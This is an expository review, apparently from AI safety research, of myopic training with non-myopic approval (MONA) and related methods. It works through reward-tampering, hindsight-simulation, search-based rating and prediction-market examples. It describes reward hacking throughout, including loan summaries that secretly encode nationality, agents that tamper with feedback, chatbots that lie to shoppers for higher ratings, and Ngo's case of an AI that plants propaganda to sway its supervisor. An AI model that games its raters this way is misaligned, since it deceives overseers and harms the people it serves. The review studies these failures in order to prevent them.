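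The MONA agent had an advantage of about 50%. With a score near 0.4, this implies that the frozen model earned about 0.2 from the same summaries, or matched the label about 60% of the time. The team's benign explanation is that MONA left the summaries neutral and the agent then learned in its second step how to decide from them. A high advantage therefore shows only that training improved the second step, and the test with changed nationalities is needed to tell whether the improvement is legitimate.

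This is discouraging for rollouts. Rating steps with a frozen model prevents the later version of the hack, which depended on a trained partner, but not the earlier version, which was apparently easier to find.

Cooperation between separate learners may be harder to establish. The team also built an auction game, left out of their main results, in which two agents could have profited by taking turns to win at a very low price. Under ordinary training, the agents tried various ways to signal their limits to each other but always went back to competitive bidding, which they also did under MONA. The team attributed this to problems with the learning set-up, so the result is weak evidence that such agents would not collude.

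### Asking about one action and taking another

Farquhar and colleagues describe their rollout variant as conceptually related to an earlier method from DeepMind. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses agents that can alter the rating on its way from the rater to the training system. For example, if a button adds 10 to every rating the system receives, a myopic agent that receives ratings for the actions it takes will learn to press the button, because doing so immediately raises its rating.

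Decoupled approval has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the rater about the other, $k$. Training then adjusts only the probability of $k$. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the rater's true rating and $c_{s'}$ the distortion in the state $s'$ to which $a$ leads. In a policy-gradient method, which shifts the policy's parameters in proportion to the rating received, the average update is

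$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into a product because $a$ and $k$ are independent. Its second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Pressing the button still inflates the ratings, but it does so alike for every query, including the query about pressing the button, so on average it favours no action.

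Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The approval came from a network the team had trained on the true rewards, so it judged apple collection very well but did not account for tampering. The figures below are averages over two seeds.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
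|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval with myopic training. The myopic agents tampered when the blocks lay on their way to the apples but did not seek them out. Decoupling then reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate to 6%, the same as that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. Ordinary training with a penalty from a trained tampering detector did much worse. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped the detector in 46%.

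However, decoupling would not have helped in the loan experiment. The derivation assumes that the distortion is the same for every query, and Uesato and colleagues note that this fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on queries about themselves. A summary that steers the frozen decision-maker is such an action. If the rater evaluates the queried summary by playing it forward, that summary steers the decision-maker during the evaluation, whichever summary the agent actually submitted.

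Decoupling also doesn't improve the rater's foresight. It may make her job harder, because she has to judge actions that nobody carries out and so can't see their results.

### Step labels from finished solutions

In mathematics, rollouts can replace human raters entirely. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score each step of a solution without paying people to label the steps. They had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and compared its final answers with the known correct one. A step's label can be the share of completions that reach the correct answer, or it can be 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are correct, the step gets 0.25 by the first rule and 1 by the second. The team used the second rule, for convenience, on about 440,000 solutions.

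Reinforcement learning with step scores based on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the GSM8K benchmark and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. With a reward model that scored only whole solutions, accuracy rose to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

MONA's rules exclude these labels, and Farquhar and colleagues cite *Math-Shepherd* as an example. The share of successful completions is the same kind of measure as the approval in the loan variant, with a correct answer replacing the loan label and the completer replacing the frozen decision-maker. An agent trained on these labels is rewarded for writing whatever gets this particular completer to the right answer. A step containing a mistake receives full marks if the completer recovers from it in at least one of eight attempts. Wang and colleagues accept that their definition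 of a good step adds some noise.

The exclusion therefore has a drawback, which its benefits may not outweigh in school mathematics, where a correct final answer is close to what the designers want and the agent cannot change the answer key. The exclusion makes more sense for tasks where the agent can influence the check, or where the check leaves out something important.

### The case for showing raters the consequences

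Hiding consequences from the rater can also do harm. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on purchases. A user may ask which of three televisions has 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the full list of features, but the user can't. If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, she is rating the purchase she expects to make, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. Falsely telling her that a television has 8K earns a high rating immediately, so this is a single-step hack.

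Their formal account turns on whose beliefs enter the score. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the state of the world, such as the real features of the televisions. $EU(s,z)$ is the benefit to be expected when a user in state of mind $z$ goes on to act in world $s$. Leaving out the symbols for time and preferences, the foresight and hindsight values are

$$V_{\text{fore}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]\qquad\qquad V_{\text{hind}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

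In $V_{\text{fore}}$ the world is drawn from the user's beliefs $b$, which a lie can make more favorable, whereas in $V_{\text{hind}}$ it is drawn from a world model $P$ that does not take the conversation as input. Lying about the television therefore cannot make the simulated television better in $V_{\text{hind}}$. The user's state of mind still matters in both, because it determines what she buys.

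Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has a simulated user choose a product. A world model then reveals whether the product meets her requirement, and a rater compares the conversations only after seeing this outcome. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users, the raters and the world. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. They measured true utility as 0 if the user bought nothing, −1 if the product failed her requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

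When Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a satisfaction of only 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the world model did not have to be stronger than the chatbot.

The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who shopped for items that had to meet assigned requirements. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought an item could then return it.

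| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally. This is good evidence that unaided ratings can miss a harmful single-step hack and that showing raters simulated consequences can expose it. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies prepared in advance, but the differences are large.

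Hindsight can still miss a false claim, as one of their transcripts shows. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models A and B both have them, at $950 and $770, and the description of model C doesn't specify. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings suggested model C. The one trained with hindsight claimed that only model A qualified, and the customer bought it. Because it met her requirement and she never learned about the cheaper one, the simulated outcome gave her no reason to complain. We can't tell from a single transcript whether the chatbot had learned to withhold information or had just made a mistake. Either way, a rater who sees only the outcome of the customer's choice cannot penalise what the chatbot said about the other options.

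### Advice to shoppers and actions in the world

Farquhar and colleagues answer that hindsight addresses sycophancy, which is a single-step hack, and cite their loan variant as an example of how it can affect multi-step ones. For future superhuman systems, they would rather keep the rater's foresight and handle single-step hacks in other ways, such as with better tools for judging difficult outputs. Both experiments are convincing for the settings they tested, and the differences between them suggest when each result should apply elsewhere.

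In both tasks, the agent learns to steer someone else, who finishes the work. In the shopping task, steering the customer toward the right television is the chatbot's job, and the simulated outcome measures what the designers care about, which is whether the television has 8K resolution. In the loan task, the simulated outcome measures agreement with labels that reward a forbidden shortcut.

The other difference is in the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model is safe, because its errors don't depend on the chatbot's output and so the chatbot has no incentive to distort it. That works as long as the agent only talks, since nothing it says changes the television. But an agent that moves a thermometer changes the world, and a simulator has to take that move as an input to show its consequences. The agent can then look for steps that the simulator or its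 instruments get wrong.

The two papers also disagree about how far ahead a rater should see. Liang and colleagues prove that, after $N$ steps of hindsight, a comparison between two courses of events differs from the complete comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 9 without hindsight and about 0.13 with 40 steps of it. More hindsight therefore makes the rating more accurate, provided the rewards are the user's real ones. If the rater instead takes them from an instrument whose readings the agent can influence, a longer simulation brings her score closer to the total of those readings, which is what the agent would have optimized under ordinary training.

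### The greenhouse played forward

The invented greenhouse example shows how much the details matter. In the table, the grower rates each opening step after someone has played out the rest of the day in a simulator. "Records" are the thermometer readings and the electricity bill.

| Who finishes the day, and what the grower sees | Plan A | Plan B | Plan H | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; she rates the step unaided | 6 | 4 | 3 | A |
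| A program that cools at fixed hours; records only | 6 | 5 | 5 | A |
| A program that cools when the display shows heat; records only | 6 | 10 | 12 | H |
| The same program; records and the plants | 6 | 10 | −5 | B |

The program with fixed hours is safe but useless. It runs the cooling whatever the display shows, so neither chilled soil nor a thermometer in the shed saves any electricity. The program that responds to the display reveals the value of Plan B, because it leaves the cooling off while the soil keeps the greenhouse cool. It also completes Plan H, because it still follows the display when the thermometer is in the shed. To reveal the value of an unfamiliar step, a continuation has to react to what the agent has set up, which also lets the agent steer it.

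A grower can tell Plan B from Plan H only by looking at the plants, and the simulation has to run long enough for the damage to appear. If the plants still look healthy at sunset but die a week later, a grower who stops the simulation at sunset will give Plan H a 12.

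## Raters that search ahead in chess and Go

The greenhouse programs played out one continuation of each step, whereas a search tries many and rates the step by the good ones it finds. Chess and Go programs have long used searches to label moves, so they show how much an agent can learn from step ratings when the rater looks far ahead.

### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned Go only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win. Training repeats the following cycle.

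1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one walks down the tree of possible moves, always taking the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for each move along the path.

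2. **Label.** The program turns the visit counts into a search probability $\pi_a$ for each move, in proportion to $N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau=1$, this is the move's share of the visits.

3. **Play.** The program draws its move from these probabilities and plays the game to the end. The result $z$ is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

4. **Train.** The program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

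$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value toward the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The new network replaces the current best network in self-play if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times, because the second move keeps leading to good positions. The labels are each move's share of the visits, 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and training shifts the network toward the second move. The next search starts from this better guess, so it can use its simulations to look further ahead.

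The second term of the loss is myopic in MONA's sense. The search computes the label before the program makes its move, and the labels of later moves don't count toward it. Game results still affect the label, because the search relies on $v$, which the first term trains to predict who wins. Of the six constructions, this is closest to simulated outcomes with the agent's own policy. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as approximate policy iteration, a staged form of reinforcement learning. Repeatedly updating a frozen model used for rollouts results in the same form.

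### The network without its search

Silver and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After training for 40 days on 29 million games, the largest AlphaGo Zero network reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching. The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and the one that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144.

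Labels from a search can evidently take a network from random play to a high level. But the network still ended up 2,130 points below the search that trained it, which is more than the gap between the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui and the full AlphaGo Zero.

The team also trained a network of the same design on expert human moves. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. Both players used search, so the difference in strength came from what their networks had learned.

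### A chess player trained on Stockfish's ratings

AlphaGo Zero's rater improved along with the agent. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, instead used a leading chess engine, Stockfish 16, as a fixed rater. The team gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, then converted its evaluations to win percentages. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, and the evaluations would have taken about 8,864 days without parallel computing.

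A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these percentages, sorted into 128 bins. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected percentage. This is very close to what Christiano imagined, with the transformer as Arthur and Stockfish as Hugh.

The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. AlphaZero is DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the same ideas. Both used 400 simulations per move when searching.

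| Player | Network's most probable move | Move the network values most | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish's student, and Stockfish itself | – | 2299 | 2711 |

The student finished 412 points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. It came closer on puzzles, solving 95.4% of 10,000, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models would close the gap.

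The student's best-known rating, 2895, comes from fast games against people on Lichess. Its teacher, Stockfish, has no comparable rating because it did not play people in this study. Against other bots there, the student was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the student's rating is lower against bots because people resign lost games that bots would keep playing, and because bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

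The student also had a little help from search. The team had labelled every forced mate as a 100% win, so a mate in three moves scored the same as a mate in five. The student could drift from one winning plan to another until it lost its advantage. The team therefore let Stockfish choose among the student's five best moves when all five had predicted win rates above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. A very strong rater can still leave an agent without direction by giving the same score to every step that keeps success possible.

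In tests with smaller models, a model trained on ratings of all legal moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one trained to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Further tests suggested that most of this advantage came from the amount of data, since a position has about thirty legal moves to rate but only one best move to copy. Rating can therefore teach more than demonstration because a rater can evaluate options that an expert would never show.

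Ruoss and colleagues also think a model trained this way is unlikely to significantly outperform its teacher. They count this limit, which is the approval ceiling discussed earlier, as a safety advantage because it restricts how many unknown capabilities training can introduce.

### Whether a searcher gives the right labels

Later work has improved both the networks and how they learn from search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network design on Leela's self-play games. The new design added over 100 Elo points to the full engine, which still uses search and later won tournaments against Stockfish.

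Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, asked whether a player that will not search should be trained to copy a search. They see two problems. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to which move wins most often when the player doesn't search. The training games also came from a player that did search, so the student later reaches positions that its teacher rarely saw. The first problem could affect any strong rater, who may approve of a step because she could follow it up well, even if the agent can't.

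Researchers trained the Leela network further by self-play without search, rewarding it for game results. After about 2,000 updates, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on a set of 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on mates in four. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In most of the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. Training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. The method deliberately kept the trained network close to the original, so these small gains don't show how much outcome rewards could have improved it.

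Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the ratings come from fast online games or matches between engines. The only other games they found were the five reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), all of which the network won against one player rated above 2100.

### Searching deeper lengthens the horizon

If a rater's approval comes from a search that looks $k$ steps past the rated step and adds up recorded reward, a short derivation shows that MONA has the same target as optimizing over $k+1$ steps.

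Let $W_k(s)$ be the highest expected total of recorded reward that any plan can collect in $k$ steps from state $s$, with $\gamma=1$. With no steps left there is nothing to collect, so $W_0(s)=0$. With $k+1$ steps left, the best plan takes one action and then continues as well as possible for $k$ steps:

$$W_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\big(r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[W_k(s')]\big)$$

The search gives action $a$ an approval of $r^A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[W_k(s')]$. MONA adds the immediate reward $r^I(s,a)=r(s,a)$ and picks the action that maximises

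$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[W_k(s')]$$

This is the expression inside the maximum above, so the myopic agent picks the first action of the best plan over $k+1$ steps. In a game with an opponent, the search assumes the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, and the argument is otherwise the same.

This corresponds to M-step myopia with $M=k+1$ and no further approval at the end. Farquhar and colleagues computed their gridworld agents with the same recursion, called value iteration, and note that $M$ rounds of it amount to M-step myopia. The match is less exact for a learned policy, which may choose its later actions partly for rewards beyond the window.

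A search usually stops before the task ends, so it needs an estimate $h$ of how good the states where it stops are. Setting $W_0=h$ gives a horizon of $k+1$ steps followed by that estimate. In AlphaGo Zero, $h$ is the value $v$, which predicts the winner, so even a search one move deep would optimize for the result of the whole game.

The invented greenhouse plans show how this affects hacks. The table splits each plan's recorded reward across three steps, assuming that the search follows each opening step with the rest of its plan.

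| Plan | Recorded reward at each step | Search depth 0 | Search depth 1 | Search depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B (good but unfamiliar) | 1, 5, 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| H (prepares a hack) | 0, 4, 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Training picks | | A | B | H |

Searching one step ahead reveals the value of Plan B, but searching two steps ahead makes the hack, Plan H, look best. A safe search depth exists here only because the hack's reward appears later than Plan B's. If it appeared sooner, every search deep enough to find Plan B would also find Plan H. Since searching further can uncover both good plans and hacks, the grower who buys a faster computer for her search may go from choosing good plans to choosing hacks without noticing.

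### Letting the rater judge the lines

The derivation depends on the search adding up recorded reward. The grower could instead use the search only to lay out possible continuations, and judge for herself where each one ends and how it gets there. Her approval for a step is then her rating of the best continuation that starts with that step.

She then has a chance to catch Plan H even if the search stops before the plants wither, because she can see that the line leaves the thermometer in a shed and the cooling turned off. She also doesn't have to think of Plan B herself, as long as she can follow it when she sees it.

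Filan gave an example from Go, where programs have introduced opening moves that look bad to people because they think they have a good reply. Once the program has countered two or three of their replies with moves they had not considered, they see that the opening was better than they thought. He said looking ten moves ahead is often enough, in games that typically last about 200 moves.

This kind of search shares a drawback with rollouts, which is that the agent gains by choosing steps whose continuations will look good to the grower. She also has to recognise a hack when she sees it laid out. That is easier than spotting it in its first step, but she may still miss it.

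The search also favours lines that she overrates. Suppose all lines are equally good and her ratings contain independent, normally distributed errors. If she rates 30 lines, the best-rated one will be overrated by about 2 standard deviations on average. With 30 options at each of three steps, there are 27,000 lines, and the best-rated one will be overrated by about 4 standard deviations on average. A deeper search gives her more information about each step but also more chances to overrate it. She could limit this by judging a few likely lines instead of the best of thousands, but she would then depend on whatever picks those lines.

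### A Go agent with an amateur's judgment

In 2025 Filan asked Lindner's team for an experiment that would measure the approval ceiling directly. He suggested training a program like AlphaGo with the value function of a 5-dan amateur as its approval, to see how far the agent would surpass its rater. A 5-dan amateur is good but much weaker than professionals or modern Go programs. An online bot of the same strength could supply the values instead of a human. In a second version, the bot would also get rollouts or some lookahead.

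Lindner called it a great proposal. He suggested that a team of experts could debate unusual moves such as move 37, but Filan thought this would be hard to arrange. When Filan jokingly asked whether DeepMind would spend $500 million on it, Lindner said that was probably not the right thing to do then. He thought others could run it because open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, and Filan suggested a graduate student with donated computing power.

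Part of the answer might not require any training. An ideal MONA agent picks the move that leads to the position with the highest approval. A Go board has only 361 points, so a program can have the bot evaluate every legal move and play the one it rates highest. Matches between this program and the original bot would measure the ceiling on a MONA agent's strength, and training would only show how close a learner gets to it. The version with lookahead amounts to adding search to the bot.

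The result would depend on what "value function" means. If it means the bot's actual chance of winning if it played on from a position, Theorem C.4 suggests that the agent should do at least as well as the bot, but someone would have to measure those chances from game results. It could also mean the bot's own estimate of who is ahead, including an amateur's misjudgments. The theorem gives no guarantee in that case, so it is the better test of the approval ceiling.

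In chess, AlphaZero's network played 215 rating points better when it chose moves by value than when it chose them by probability, and Leela's played 126 points better. Adding search gave them another 478 and 440 points, respectively. But those networks had learned their values from the games of a much stronger player that used search. A 5-dan bot would probably also gain from choosing moves by value and adding search, but it is hard to guess how much.

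### What exact rules hide

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game. The first item is perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search uses to work out where each move leads and to score finished games. The search only has to estimate the value of positions in unfinished games. A search over possible days in the greenhouse would have to rely on an imperfect model of soil, weather and plants.

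The rules also define success. Farquhar and colleagues point out that move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When a reward has flaws, a strategy that nobody understands may be a real discovery or may exploit a flaw, and people can't always tell which. In Go, the designers want every move that raises the true chance of winning, and no move can change how the program counts the score. A deeper search guided by accurate values is therefore a better rater, and results from board games can't show when searching deeper would make a rater worse.

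Even in these games, the scoring used in training can differ slightly from the scoring used in evaluation. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, because the human rules don't clearly score a game that stops early, but it played its evaluation games under Chinese rules. This difference seems to have done no harm.

Miłosz and colleagues found a more serious mismatch when they trained one version of their chess network only on puzzles. It improved more at tactics than any other version in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in actual play. They could discover this because a chess program can also play full games, whose results nobody disputes. The grower has no such check on her thermometer readings unless someone looks at the plants.

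## Asking a stronger predictor or a prediction market

A grower who cannot model the greenhouse well enough to search ahead can pay someone who understands it better. She could commission a research team, run a forecasting model, or open a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets and entire research projects among the ways to construct approval, and note that slow methods still work if the ratings are prepared offline. MONA then restricts the agent to plans that make sense to the predictor, which may understand far more than she does. But she now has a principal-agent problem, because she relies on a predictor whose work she cannot fully check.

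### From a price to an approval score

Suppose the grower wants to score the opening step of Plan B, opening the roof before dawn. She creates a contract that pays $1 for each point of recorded reward from that step to the end of the day. If the agent takes a different step, she cancels all trades and returns the money. A trader who expects 10 points gains by buying below $10 and selling above it, so the price should settle near the traders' expectation. The grower opens one market for each candidate step and uses the price as the score:

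$$r^{A}(s,a)=\text{price}(s,a)\approx\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]$$

Here $R$ is the total recorded reward from the step onwards. It already includes the reward for the step itself, so she leaves out $r^{I}$.

The price can mislead the rater if the agent knows something the traders don't. If the agent opens the roof only when it senses a cold night, the traders will assume a cold night when they price the contract, and the price will overstate the value of an open roof on a warm one. The rater can avoid this by showing the traders everything the agent sees, or by choosing some steps at random and paying out only on those.

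Traders set the price before later states occur, so those states can't affect the score. The theorem behind MONA therefore still applies, but it gives little protection, because it excludes a step's actual outcome from the score while still allowing a good prediction of that outcome. An accurate price is the long-run value of the recorded reward, and using that value as approval turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. If the traders are models that learn from how earlier contracts paid out, they act as a critic, the component that many reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict total reward.

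### A truthful forecast of a hack

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with their loan task, where the agent's summaries secretly carried the applicant's nationality. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward, without mentioning that the agent wasn't meant to earn it this way. A neutral summary earns at most 0.4 points and one that reveals nationality up to 1, so the contract for the second could trade at more than twice the price. The rater would then approve the summary and unknowingly reinforce the hack.

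These traders haven't lied, but the contract pays them for predicting a number correctly, and they earn nothing extra for explaining to the rater why it is high.

Lindner told Filan that a market might still work if all its participants thought like the rater and overlooked the hack, but that it could fail if some of them recognised it. In the greenhouse, the contract for Plan H would trade at $3 if everyone valued moving the thermometer to the shed as the grower does. A single trader who works out the plan can buy at $3 and collect $12, and with enough money she will keep buying until the price approaches $12. Markets are useful because their prices can reflect what only a few people know, but this also makes them unsafe here, where those few people know about the hack.

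A research team is less risky in this respect, because the grower can ask it questions. A team that has thought through Plan H would probably mention the dead plants, while a forecasting model trained only for accuracy would return 12. The MONA team later made it a rule that raters should not use a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, to forecast the future and then score whether they like the result.

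### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) that the problem extends to any rater good enough to train a capable agent. He imagined a model that writes bestselling novels and receives approval for one paragraph at a time.

1. The model plans a series of paragraphs that make a good novel but also contain propaganda in favour of AI.
2. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, which means that she reads the propaganda in her prediction.
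3. The propaganda influences her, so she scores the first paragraph a little higher. Training then reinforces the planning that manipulated her.

Ngo argued that if the supervisor's predictions are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, they will also be too vague to reward other plans that depend on such details. To train an agent to build a rocket, for example, she has to see the value of particular nuts and bolts months before they are needed. Ngo thought that engineering generally tolerates less imprecision than persuasion, so a supervisor who can foresee the rocket can probably also foresee the propaganda.

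He also showed that any approval function $M(s,a)$ has an equivalent reward for ordinary training:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

An agent that takes action $a$ under this reward and then acts optimally collects $R$ plus $\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$, which adds up to $M(s,a)$. Both kinds of training therefore favour the same actions. So the safety of the method depends on how the rater arrives at $M$, and is not guaranteed by myopia itself.

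Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed in the comments that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the present. But he argued that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He mentioned an agent that was rewarded for points in a boat race and learned to drive in circles, which a person rating each action would not have approved of.

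Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the supervisor approves of each step according to how many berries she expects it to bring, she will approve of steps that gain the agent power, for the same reason that a reward for berries encourages them. Shah thought the supervisor would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Another commenter doubted that many separate judgments would happen to add up to a dangerous policy, but Ngo said the judgments were not separate, because they were all based on the same expected result.

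Shah concluded that he and Ngo mainly disagreed about whether people can give approval without estimating consequences. Shah thought people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and that a rater with enough help could be more capable than the agent. Ngo expected that raters would have to judge truly new strategies by predicting their results.

Ngo's argument seems right about a market in recorded reward, because such a market only predicts results. It is weaker against the unaided grower, who marks down the move to the shed partly because thermometers belong near plants. She would do so even if she had no idea how the day would end. This protects against the move to the shed, but it also leads her to mark down Plan B, which was Ngo's other complaint. He thought judging steps without seeing their effects would have set back AlphaGo's development by years or decades.

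### Seeing the result but not the route

Filan put the novel example to Lindner in 2025. Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy could be optimal under myopic training but thought training was much less likely to find it. Training moves a model in small steps toward whatever scores slightly better, but he read Ngo's example as starting with a model that already plans to manipulate its supervisor.

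Filan's story of a chemical that leaves its rater woozy and pleased doesn't depend on such a plan. If the rater foresees her later thumbs up and counts it as a reason to approve now, slightly stronger versions of the chemical score slightly higher, so training can reach a harmful one in small steps. Lindner did not object to the story's logic, but he questioned how often a step that looks good now would also happen to set up a hack.

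A prediction market on recorded reward makes this more likely. If traders in the loan task detect even a faint hint at nationality, the price rises a little and training tends to strengthen the hint. The agent doesn't have to plan the hack in advance, because training rewards each small improvement.

The woozy rater foresees a high reward but does not see what is wrong with it, which is the middle state that Filan considered dangerous. Lindner hoped that a rater who imagines the future herself would avoid this state, because she would either not think of the hack or not understand how it leads to a high reward.

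This is a reasonable defence of a rater who makes her own predictions, since she has to imagine some way the result could come about. It does not cover a rater who reads a market price. The traders may know how the result would come about, but she sees only their estimate of it.

Even without a market, a rater can approve of a program or company because she trusts it to achieve its goal, without knowing how it will do so. Filan suggested forbidding her to approve of any step that sets up another optimizer, meaning something that pursues a goal by its own methods. But he saw that this rule would be hard to apply because so many things are optimizers of a kind, and he said that even talking with friends is a bit like making one.

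### Changing what the forecasters predict

The grower could instead ask forecasters to predict how a panel will judge the step later, when the panel knows more. The table continues the invented example.

| What the forecasters predict | Plan A | Plan B | Plan H | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 6 | 10 | 12 | H |
| Verdict of a panel that reads the same records | 6 | 10 | 12 | H |
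| Verdict of a panel that inspects the plants a week later | 6 | 10 | −5 | B |

A panel improves the forecast only if it has access to something the agent did not control. It does not have to be reliable, though. Suppose it discovers the dead plants with probability $q$ and otherwise trusts the records. The forecast for Plan H is then

$$-5q+12(1-q)=12-17q$$

This falls below Plan B's 10 once $q$ exceeds 2/17, or about 12%. If Plan A were the only alternative, the panel would have to discover the damage more than 35% of the time for Plan H to score lower. But training also rewards the agent for hiding the damage. A version of Plan H that the panel catches only 5% of the time scores 11.15, which beats Plan B again.

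The panel also takes time and money. The grower could convene it for one step in fifty and cancel the other contracts, but traders would then have less reason to study each step unless she raised the stakes. If the agent's work can sway the panel, forecasters will include that in their estimates, much as Ngo's supervisor rewarded propaganda that she had only predicted. Choosing panel members who have had no contact with the agent would therefore help.

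Another remedy is to have the forecaster explain how the step leads to the predicted result, and the grower approves only as far as the explanation justifies. An honest explanation of Plan H would reveal the hack. If the forecaster instead claimed that the shed protects the thermometer from damp, that might justify a 6 but hardly a 12, and she could take the gap as a warning. However, some forecasters know from past data that a step works without knowing why, and others may invent a convincing explanation. She also has to reject good steps whose explanation she can't follow. Her approval is then limited by what she can understand once someone has explained it, which is still more than she can work out alone.

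She could also pay forecasters to expose bad routes by running a market on the panel's verdict. If the contract for Plan H trades at $12 because other traders expect the panel to see only the records, a trader who understands the plan can sell the contract, tell the panel to look at the plants, and gain $17 when the verdict comes in at −5. In a market on recorded reward, the same trader would make $9 on each contract bought at $3 and have no reason to tell anyone about the plants.

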